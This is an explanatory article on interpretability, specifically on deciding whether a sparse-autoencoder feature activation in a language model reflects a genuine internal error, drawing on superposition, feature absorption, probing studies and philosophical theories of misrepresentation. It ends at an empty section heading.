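# Deciding when an internal feature activation counts as a model error

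## Features, labels and the ways an activation can look wrong

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists, layer by layer, to produce an output. The list at one layer and one position in the text is the model's hidden state at that point. Interpretability researchers try to work out what hidden states stand for. One of their main methods is to break a state into features and give each feature a label, which is a short description. A feature is a direction or unit that seems to stand for one thing, such as text in Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge.

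Sometimes a feature is active where its label does not fit. This may mean that the model has made an internal error by representing something that is not there, but there are several other possible explanations, most of which involve no error by the model. In the best-known example, a model answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 while neurons associated with Bible verses were active.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

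A neuron is one number in a layer's list. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to label even though they are the obvious unit to choose. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

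The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

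This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours. Networks can tolerate this if features are rare enough that they seldom occur together and a later step cuts off small values. A neuron's axis is another direction in the same space, so the neuron responds partly to any feature whose direction lies near that axis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, therefore warns against treating a polysemantic neuron as a failure of training.

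Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and splits its prediction among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that fires for both because its loss is lower. So a neuron firing on two unrelated inputs is not evidence of an error.

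### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network. Researchers train it on recorded states of the first network, to rewrite each state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. For a hidden state h, the activation of feature i is

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction the feature looks for, $b_i$ is a fixed offset (usually a negative one, which then acts as a threshold), and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The feature "fires" when its activation is above zero or above some stated threshold. The SAE then rebuilds the state from the activations:

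$$h = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i \, d_i + e$$

Each $d_i$ is a decoder direction, which feature i adds to the state when it fires. The term $b_{dec}$ is a constant, and e is the remainder, the part of the state that the SAE does not reconstruct. Training minimises the squared size of the remainder plus a penalty on the total activation, and the penalty keeps most features at zero for any one token (a word or piece of a word).

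The remainder can be large. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports on SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's states, so up to about a third may be left unlabeled in the remainder. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, cites a harsher test in which researchers replaced internal states of GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

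A two-dimensional case shows how the arithmetic works. Let w = (0.8, 0.6) and b = −0.5.

- The state (1, 0.5) gives 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the feature fires.
- The state (0.4, 0.3) gives 0.32 + 0.18 − 0.5 = 0, so it does not.

Suppose the decoder direction is also (0.8, 0.6), the constant is zero and no other feature is active. The SAE then rebuilds the first state as 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.48, 0.36), leaving a remainder of (0.52, 0.14).

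The state (0.4, 0.3) points exactly along w, so it contains some of the feature's concept, but the threshold reduces the activation to zero. Suppose the model uses the direction of another state, (1, 0), for a different concept. The activation there is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the feature fires even though its own concept is absent. Two directions in a real model would normally overlap far less than these do, but a real model also has far more directions. A zero or faint activation is therefore only weak evidence of whether the feature's concept is present.

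Both problems show up in a feature that Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That 81% is the feature's precision, the share of its firings that fit its label. Precision is only 25% where the feature is barely active, but 98% where its activation is above 5. The feature's sensitivity, the share of fitting inputs on which it fires, is also imperfect. In a random sample, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another feature specific to Arabic script fired on exactly those five. When a more specific feature fires in place of a general one like this, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call it absorption.

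### Where labels come from

An SAE's features come without labels, so someone has to write them. The standard method is to collect the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and describe what they have in common. With millions of features, a language model writes the labels and usually scores them too, a process called automated interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that readers tend to project familiar concepts onto the examples and that plausible descriptions can be found even for arbitrarily chosen directions. They also note that annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an older language model, dramatically different meanings depending on which data set the examples came from. The strongest examples can be unrepresentative. The top activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found are essentially all references to the bridge, while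 weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a label of this kind describes when a feature fires, which need not match what the feature does to the rest of the computation. By their criterion, which depends on cut-offs they chose, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models push the output towards a coherent group of words. Some features may have no word-like meaning for a label to capture. A label is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, and a surprising activation may be the first evidence that the label is wrong.

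### Wrong answers and wrong internal states

An output error is an incorrect answer. An internal error, or misrepresentation, is an internal state that represents something false and that the model uses as if it were true. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them when they find an odd feature alongside a wrong answer.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. The model answered 8 every time. Yet a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read one quantity off the internal state, recovered the count almost perfectly at every layer after the initial embedding. The 8 came from one block at layer 14 of 16, and setting that block's output to zero changed the wrong answer. The probe result rests on thirteen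 prompts that differed only in the number of repetitions, so the probe may have picked up the length of the prompt rather than the count. But the evidence that the wrong answer came from a late block doesn't depend on the probe, and it makes it unlikely that the model simply lost the count in an early layer.

The same split appears in a higher-stakes setting. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear classifier on one layer of the model Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign clinical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that a random hazardous case scores above a random benign one. In its written answers, the model flagged 45.1% of the hazards. These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other, as the paper does, isn't very meaningful. Still, the model evidently contained information that would have identified many of the hazards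 it missed.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, adds that training can change how a model uses an internal state in its answers while leaving most of that state unchanged. He compared six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI, the models often ranked them the wrong way round, although probes on their internal states could distinguish the texts well. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it helped with negated statements. Probes could detect whether such a statement was true perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, yet several models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training.

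Probes show only that information is present in a state, and the model may never use it. But the studies are enough to show that a wrong answer doesn't imply that the model represented the input wrongly. A wrong representation doesn't imply a wrong answer either, since a model could represent the "bank" in a sentence about loans as a riverbank and still say correctly that the word has four letters.

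### Six explanations of a surprising activation

Bricken and colleagues faced this problem with their Arabic feature, whose weak activations often fell on text that did not count as Arabic. They considered three possible explanations: their test for Arabic script might be missing some cases, the model might be unsure, or the SAE might be too small, so that features it had failed to recover leaked into the ones it had recovered. A general list would need to include a few other explanations.

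Suppose a feature labelled "rivers" fires on the word "bank" in the sentence "She went to the bank to ask about a loan." The six explanations below use invented details, and each is consistent with this observation.

- The SAE is at fault. The model keeps rivers and lending apart, but the SAE has merged them into one feature.
- The label is wrong or too narrow. The feature stands for the word "bank" in any sense, and its strongest examples happened to come from texts about rivers.
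- The reference standard is wrong, that is, the stated ground truth against which someone judged the activation. An earlier paragraph places this bank on a quay beside the Thames, and the annotator saw only the one sentence.
- The activation is inert. The feature fires, but removing it leaves the model's continuation practically unchanged.
- The model misrepresents the input and acts on it. It continues the story with her dipping her feet in the water, and with the feature removed it continues with a loan officer.
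- The evidence does not decide. Annotators disagree about the label, and removing the feature changes the continuation in some runs and not in others.

Only the fifth of these is a model error. More than one can apply at once, as when a label is too narrow and the activation is also inert.

The first three are all plausible. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in toy models, where the true features are known, that an SAE which allows too few features to fire at once mixes correlated concepts together, and that this affects every feature it learns. If someone took the Golden Gate Bridge feature's label literally, its activation on a text about another landmark would look wrong. Bricken and colleagues used a mechanical rule as the reference standard for a DNA sequence feature. The rule accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation,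 which the feature caught. A naive comparison would have counted those activations as errors by the feature.

The checks that follow rule out these explanations one by one, and their order matters because each check relies on the earlier ones. Ablation, which means removing a feature's contribution while the model runs, is easy to misread if the feature's label has not been tested. Suppose ablating the "rivers" feature makes the model continue the sentence about the loan badly. This could mean that a mistaken idea of rivers was steering the model, or that the feature stands for the word "bank" in any sense and the ablation removed something the model was using correctly. Only a tested label can distinguish the two. The label, in turn, cannot be tested properly on a feature that merges two concepts, because any single description will fail on half the examples, and annotators cannot judge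 whether a concept is present until someone has stated what it is.

As a practical exception, it can make sense to ablate early and drop the activations that don't affect the answer in question, because ablation takes less work than human annotation. An activation that does change the output still has to go through the checks on the SAE, the label and the reference standard before it counts as an error.

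## Stating what the feature should represent

An activation is wrong only relative to a statement of what the feature should represent. For example, the "rivers" feature discussed earlier fires on "bank" in a sentence about a loan. This is an error if an investigator decided beforehand that the feature should represent rivers. But an investigator who decides afterwards can look at the same data and say that the feature represents the word "bank" in any sense, which makes the activation correct. Deciding afterwards can also work against the model, since someone who suspects a mistake can usually find a description narrow enough to make the activation wrong. So investigators have to decide what the feature should represent before they look at the disputed activation.

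Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 85 statements in four classes (coherent, contradictory, paradoxical and underdetermined) and picked out SAE features that were most active on each class. One feature fired on 25% of the paradoxes and on 6–8% of the statements in the other classes. If we label this feature "paradox", whether its other firings count as errors depends on how we classify the statements. Lee classed the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank until none of the originals is left, as underdetermined, but many people would call it a paradox. If the feature fired on it, that would be an error by Lee's classification and a success by theirs. Lee therefore treats the features as candidates and doesn't claim to have identified what they mean.

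### When a state can be wrong at all

Some internal states can't be wrong about a property because they don't represent it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for saying that a model's states represent a property. She offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

- Information: the states carry information about the property.
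- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before observing the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose half the sentences in a test set have a plural subject, and a feature fires on 90% of those and on 10% of the others. The uncertainty about the subject's number is 1 bit beforehand and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the feature carries 0.53 bits of mutual information. This measures the feature's behaviour over the whole set. As Harding points out, it makes no sense to ask how much mutual information a single activation carries. A feature can therefore be wrong about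 one sentence only if it is right about many others. If it fires equally often on singular and plural subjects, it doesn't represent number, so none of its activations count as errors about number.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would remove that information from the state, keep everything else the same, and check whether the output gets worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model is given "The man with the children" and assigns 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If it was using the subject's number, removing that information should bring the two near 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also change the output, but would be no evidence that the model had been using the subject's number.

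In Harding's test for misrepresentation, the investigator changes the state so that it carries the true value of the property and checks whether the output improves. In her invented example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, moving the state towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The investigator has to specify the true value and what counts as a better output before running the test, and Harding stipulates both as part of the task. The test can therefore show whether a state is wrong by a given standard, but it can't supply that standard.

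Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions close to the first two and drops the third. A correct representation can lead to failure, and a mostly false one can lead to success. For example, someone who reads a correct map of Toronto with a reversed compass will get lost every time, while someone whose map is right only about the highways will do fine if they drive only on highways. This limits Harding's test, since correcting a false state won't improve the output if the falsehood was harmless in that task. Harding partly allows for this, writing that misrepresentation typically, but not always, makes performance worse.

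Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task. A city map helps its owner get from any point to any other, and a state that represents the subject's grammatical number should likewise matter for more than one kind of sentence. A standard should therefore name the range of inputs it covers. Yetman also notes that machine-learning writers use "feature" for both the unit inside the model and whatever that unit represents, and a standard should keep the two apart. Saying "the plural feature fired" when unit 512 fires assumes that the unit should fire when the subject is plural, which is a claim that someone can test.

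### A circuit whose middle variable can be wrong

A wrong internal state is easiest to recognize in a system where every part has a known function. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

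A circuit of three equality tests solves the task. Its four inputs, A₁ to A₄, are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The table shows one example, two different shapes and two smiling faces, in a normal run and in two runs where someone overrides the middle of the circuit.

| Run | A₁, A₂ (shapes) | A₃, A₄ (faces) | B₁ | B₂ | C |
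|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B₂ set to 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B₁ set to 1 and B₂ set to 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the normal run the shapes differ and the faces match, so the correct answer is 0. Setting B₂ to 0 makes the circuit behave as if the faces differed, and it gives the wrong answer. B₂ satisfies all of Harding's conditions because it normally tracks whether the faces match, C depends on it, and here it has the wrong value. Its content comes from what normally sets it and what then uses it.

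In the last row, both middle variables are wrong, the two errors cancel, and the circuit gives the correct answer.

A neural network has no part marked B₂, and several units may share its job. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network by hand in which two units do so:

$$H_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_3 - A_4), \qquad H_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_4 - A_3)$$

Both units are zero when the faces match, and exactly one is positive when they differ. Only the two units together therefore represent whether the faces match. If someone labelled H₃ "the faces differ", the network would appear to miss half of the differing pairs, because H₃ does not activate on them. In a trained network that had learned the same task, researchers found the circuit only after rotating the space of hidden states, so its variables lay along directions that combined many neurons.

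### Why an error needs an imperfect description

Suppose a trained network matches this circuit on nearly every input, but for one pair of different faces it enters the state it normally enters for matching faces and then answers wrongly. It seems natural to say that the network has misrepresented the faces as matching.

Geiger and colleagues point out that a second circuit fits this network better, one identical to the first except that its middle variable also takes the value 1 for that one pair. On this description, the state stands for "the faces match, or they are this particular pair", which is true. The network has therefore made no internal error and perfectly computes a slightly odd function.

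An investigator can explain away any supposed misrepresentation in the same way, by adding the exception to the description. To call the state wrong, the investigator has to prefer the simpler description even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest several grounds for doing so. The larger system may treat the odd answer as a mistake and correct itself towards the simple circuit. The simple description may also better predict what the system will do next, which an investigator can check. For example, if a child succeeds with shapes and faces, the simple circuit predicts that she will also succeed with up and down arrows, provided she can tell them apart, while a list of the cases she has got right so far, with the exceptions written in, predicts nothing about arrows. If she fails with arrows, her version of B₂ represents at most sameness within some limited domain.

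Preferring simple descriptions doesn't always favour calling a mismatch an error. Suppose a network departs from "same shape" on ten pairs out of 10,000. If the ten have nothing in common, it is reasonable to call them errors. If they are exactly the pairs in which one shape is the mirror image of the other, then "same shape, ignoring reflection" is nearly as simple and fits every case. It is then better to conclude that the network computes a different relation from the one the investigator had in mind. A pattern in a feature's supposed errors is therefore a reason to doubt the description first. The mapping between description and network has to be simple too, because if mappings can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits almost any network that performs the task.

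### Flies, pellets and the disjunction problem

Philosophers ran into this difficulty decades ago while trying to explain how a brain state can be about anything. The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. On this theory, the person's state means "cat or crumpled paper", so the person has made no mistake. This is called the disjunction problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, its best-known version comes from a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor, who asked why a state should mean "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head" if both can cause it.

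The usual example is a frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. When it snaps at a pellet, its visual state may mean "fly" and be wrong, or "fly or pellet" and be right. The state correlates with both flies and pellets, so correlation alone doesn't settle which it means. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that even recent theories built on information alone do not fully solve the problem of error.

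A state can also be active when what it represents is absent, without any error. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Mick talks about his childhood dog, which reminds Scott of his childhood cat. Scott's idea of a cat is active although no cat is there, but he hasn't misjudged anything. A language model may well have many activations of this kind. The "rivers" feature could fire on "bank" because the two words often occur together, while the model still treats the bank as a lender. A standard for that feature has to specify whether it should fire whenever a text brings rivers to mind or only when the text is about rivers.

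One family of replies appeals to biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which leaves room for error because things don't always perform their functions. He also saw that it can be unclear what a state has the function of indicating. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment free of the oxygen that harms them. A bar magnet held above them will draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The magnets have made an error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

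Fodor made the same point about the frog. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, then detecting one was as useful as detecting the other, and we can't tell from the frog's history which of them its state means. Defenders of function-based accounts reply that selection depends on what caused the benefit. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but selection favoured them for the pumping. This reply rules out side effects like the noise, but it doesn't distinguish between two steps of the same useful process, and the frog caught flies by responding to small, dark, moving things.

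Ruth Millikan resolves this by looking at the consumer, the part of the animal that uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system has fed frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state means "frog food" and the pellet is an error. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls, whose content depends on how the monkeys that hear them behave. Karen Neander instead looks at the producer, the frog's visual system. It can't detect nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. It responds to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state means, and the frog is right about the pellet. Her account still allows for errors, for instance when a brain-damaged frog snaps at an experimenter's hand.

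Millikan's and Neander's accounts both have awkward consequences. A frog needs its food to be free of infection and needs no crow to be nearby, and critics object that Millikan's account includes all of these conditions in the content of the frog's state. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to find it, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's account, their state means that there are no predators around, although a kimu might not recognise a predator if it met one. Neander's account avoids this result, but it covers only sensory states. It would have to be extended to explain a thought about tomorrow, because future events don't cause present thoughts.

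### What could play the part of function in a trained network

Training is the obvious counterpart to natural selection. It adjusts a network's weights according to their effect on a measured loss, so a mechanism can exist in a network because it improved the network's predictions. Some defenders of function-based accounts allow learning to confer functions. Harding notes that functions should be easier to identify in a network than in an animal, because the network's developers wrote down what they were optimising. But she adds that a modern model goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and that it is unclear whether what it learns within a single prompt should also count.

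The earlier layers then correspond to the producer and the later layers to the consumer. On Neander's approach, a feature involved in verb agreement would represent the pattern in the text that the earlier layers learned to respond to, which might be a plural noun close to the verb. On Millikan's approach, it would represent what had to be true for the later layers to improve their predictions by using the feature, which is that the verb's subject was plural.

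The analogy is weaker for SAE features than for the model's own parts. Training shaped the model's weights, but a separate network found the feature afterwards. If no later layer uses the feature's direction, it has no consumer, and there is little reason to think that training gave it a function. Investigators can also seldom find out which texts shaped a given mechanism, so in practice they have to infer its function from what it does now.

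### Four standards and one sentence

People tend to judge a feature's activation by one of four standards: the feature's label, the facts that matter for the user's task, the feature's causal role in the model, or its usefulness for predicting the training data.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the common view that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Some other states don't have to be true, and there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. Pre-training on text optimises a model to match the probabilities of the next token, so the standard for its internal states is how much they contribute to that. The model might even learn an inaccurate picture of the world because it is simpler and makes the text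 easier to predict, and that picture would still meet the standard. Hofweber and colleagues add that fine-tuning can change the standard. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth.

Their argument is about whether models have beliefs, and they grant that the states may represent the world. The argument is a good reason not to call every false activation a malfunction, but it doesn't show that activations can't be false, since what the imaginary chef imagines is also false. It also applies less clearly to the assistants most people use, because developers fine-tune them after pre-training.

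The same activation can count as an error under one standard but not under another. Suppose a feature labelled "plural subject" fires on "The key to the cabinets", and the model continues with "are". The subject is "key", so standard English requires "is". The feature and all the figures below are invented.

The activation is wrong according to the label, because the subject is singular. We can judge this without an experiment, but the judgment is reliable only if the label is. If the annotator had written "plural noun just before the verb", the same activation would have been correct.

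If we judge an activation by the user's task, the verdict depends on the user. For an editor who wants "is", a state that favours "are" is wrong. Harding's test would check this by moving the state towards "singular" and looking for a rise in the probability of "is". A psychologist who uses the model to predict hurried writers' mistakes may want "are", since people also make this one. The model's internal state is the same in both cases, so we can use this standard to judge whether an activation causes trouble for someone, but not to determine what the feature represents.

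Judging a feature by its causal role requires testing it on more sentences. Suppose experiments have shown that later layers use the feature to choose between singular and plural verbs. The feature could be tracking the number of the subject or the number of the nearest noun. These match in most sentences, but they differ in some, such as those beginning "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. An investigator tests the feature on 1,000 sentences where the two differ, leaving out the one that started the dispute.

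- If the feature follows the subject in 940 of them, it represents the subject's number and sometimes fails. The activation on "The key to the cabinets" is a misrepresentation.
- If it follows the nearest noun in 940, then "cabinets" is plural and the feature has tracked it correctly. The fault lies in using the nearest noun to choose the verb.
- If the split is 550 to 450, neither description is good enough to support a verdict.

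Millikan would dispute the second verdict. The later layers use the feature to choose a verb form, and this helps only when the subject is plural, so on her account the activation means "plural subject" and is wrong. Neander would accept the verdict. The two would agree on how the mechanism works and what changing it would do, so no further experiment will settle their disagreement. The practical answer is to report separately what triggers the feature and what the model uses it for, and to say which is the standard for judging errors.

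If the standard is usefulness for prediction, whether this counts as an error depends on whether one is judging the activation or the feature. Suppose that in the training text "is" follows phrases like this 95% of the time and "are" the other 5%, while the model gives "is" 40% and "are" 60%. Its average loss on these phrases is about 0.90, when the lowest possible is about 0.20. The activation has made the prediction worse. But if such phrases occur in only one sentence in 200, the extra loss averages about 0.0035 per sentence. A small model with limited capacity might still predict better overall with a rule that follows the nearest noun, and then the feature is doing what training selected it for.

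To claim that a feature misrepresents a text, we must first establish what the feature stands for from its causal role, and then check whether that is true of the text. The feature's label is a first guess at its causal role. The user's task determines whether an error is worth fixing, and the training data may explain how the error arose.

### Writing the standard down

The investigator should write the standard in terms that an annotator can apply without seeing the activation or the model's answer. The investigator should also decide borderline cases in advance, such as whether "team" counts as a plural subject in "The team are playing well," which is ordinary English in Britain but a mistake to most Americans.

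For a claim that a feature fired wrongly, the standard should use "only if" and not "if and only if". The longer phrase would also make every silence on a plural subject an error, and a more specific feature may have fired instead. The standard should also name the use that the model makes of the feature, because an activation that the model doesn't use can't mislead it. One sentence can hold all of this:

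> In [range of inputs], [feature, with its layer and threshold] should fire on [position in the text] only if [condition that a reader can check], because the model uses it to [role].

For the invented feature, it would read:

> The model uses feature 512 at layer 12 to choose between singular and plural verb forms. In present-tense English statements, the feature should therefore exceed 0.5 on the last token before the main verb only if that verb's subject is plural.

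## Ruling out faults of the sparse autoencoder

After writing down the standard, the investigator can ask whether the disputed activation reflects the model. SAE training doesn't directly reward finding the concepts the model uses, though researchers hope the features will be those concepts. So a feature can fire or stay silent for reasons that have little to do with how the model handles the text.

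### Absorption and splitting

Suppose a model's state on the word "short" contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the word itself and one for "starts with S". An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If its "short" feature points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same state with one activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both versions rebuild the state perfectly, but training favours the second because it penalises total activation. The "starts with S" feature then fires on other S-words but not on "short", which is called absorption.

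Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced feature absorption in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's version of the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific one was present.

They then found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with a public set of SAEs called Gemma Scope. A layer 3 feature seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not fire on "short", which the model can spell. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. This feature's direction overlapped with "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the state. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's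 preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction.

So a feature's failure to fire is poor evidence that the model has missed something. Absorption can also make a feature misleading when it does fire. An investigator who saw the "short" feature influence a spelling answer might conclude that an irrelevant idea about length had interfered, when the feature had supplied the correct first letter.

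Splitting is less troublesome. A concept that has one feature in a small SAE may have several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE had one feature for "starts with lower-case L" and another for "starts with capital L". It is not an error for either feature to stay inactive on the other's cases, so an investigator should test them as a group. To find such groups, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1) by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split.

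They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs that had more features or let fewer fire at once. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features don't fire at all and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

### Too few or too many active features

Absorption happens when one concept implies another, while mixing can happen when two concepts are only correlated. Mixing also depends on how many SAE features can be active per token.

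One toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* has five true features, with an average of two present at a time. One of them, A, tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE that let an average of two features fire recovered all five. Another SAE started at this correct solution but let an average of only 1.8 fire. Training moved it away from the correct solution, and its versions of the other four features each took on some of A. When A instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those versions took on a negative amount of A.

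The SAE learns mixed features because they reconstruct the states more accurately. In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same limit. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would pick the wrong one. Letting too many features fire also caused mixing, but the SAE still learned many of the features correctly.

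If the "rivers" feature has taken on some of "boats" in this way, it might fire faintly on a text about a boat in a garage. The label wouldn't fit the text, but the model wouldn't have confused garages with rivers.

Mixing tends to make an SAE's decoder directions more alike, so investigators can look for it by training SAEs with different limits on how many features can fire per token and comparing the average cosine similarity between pairs of directions, ignoring its sign. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In the toy models, this average was lowest at the correct limit. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once the limit fell much below about 200, and the SAEs' features were also most useful for classifying texts at around 200. Many public SAEs allow fewer than 100. The measure is better at showing that a limit is too low than at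 finding the best one, because the average can be nearly constant over a wide range of limits. A single limit may also be too low for some features and too high for others.

### Cut-offs that depend on other features

A TopK SAE scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores. A feature can therefore drop to zero because other features now score higher, even if its own score has barely changed. Likewise, a feature with a low score can be active because few other features score highly on that text.

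In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword short texts, checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same, and counted how often a feature that fired on the original in GPT-2 also fired on the new version. With 12,288 features and k = 128, common features fired again 95.6% of the time and rare ones 58.5%. When they varied k and the number of features separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average rate for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while quadrupling the number of features made almost no difference.

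A larger k lets more features fire but makes a given feature's firing less stable, because it moves the cut-off down to where many features have nearly equal scores and a small change can reorder them. Among the eighth of firings closest to the cut-off, 94.1% disappeared after rewording, compared with 0.6% of the eighth furthest above it.

Huang and colleagues averaged the model's state over each text before applying the SAE, so these percentages may not apply to a disputed activation on a single word. The problem was also much milder in a Qwen model, where rare features survived more than 90% of the time. But the mechanism follows from the TopK rule itself, so anyone using a TopK SAE should report how far above the cut-off the activation was.

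### How often features miss similar text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without using labels, so that a bad label couldn't make a good feature look insensitive. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired and asked a language model to write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new passages on which it fired.

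In a test on a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, 1,347 features had labels that scored at least 0.9 in automated interpretation. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Bad imitations don't fully explain the misses. Human annotators, who didn't know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages on which the feature had fired.

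About 6% of well-labelled features therefore failed to fire on at least half of the passages they should have fired on. This figure doesn't cover the 79% of sampled features that Tian and colleagues had to exclude because the features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened.

Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and that it rose when more features could fire. Huang and colleagues found that size had almost no effect and that letting more features fire made rare ones less reliable. The studies used different kinds of SAE and different tests, and Tian and colleagues left out the rarest features, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But they make it unsafe to infer a feature's sensitivity from its SAE's settings. Testing the feature itself takes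 only a few dozen passages.

### What random baselines score

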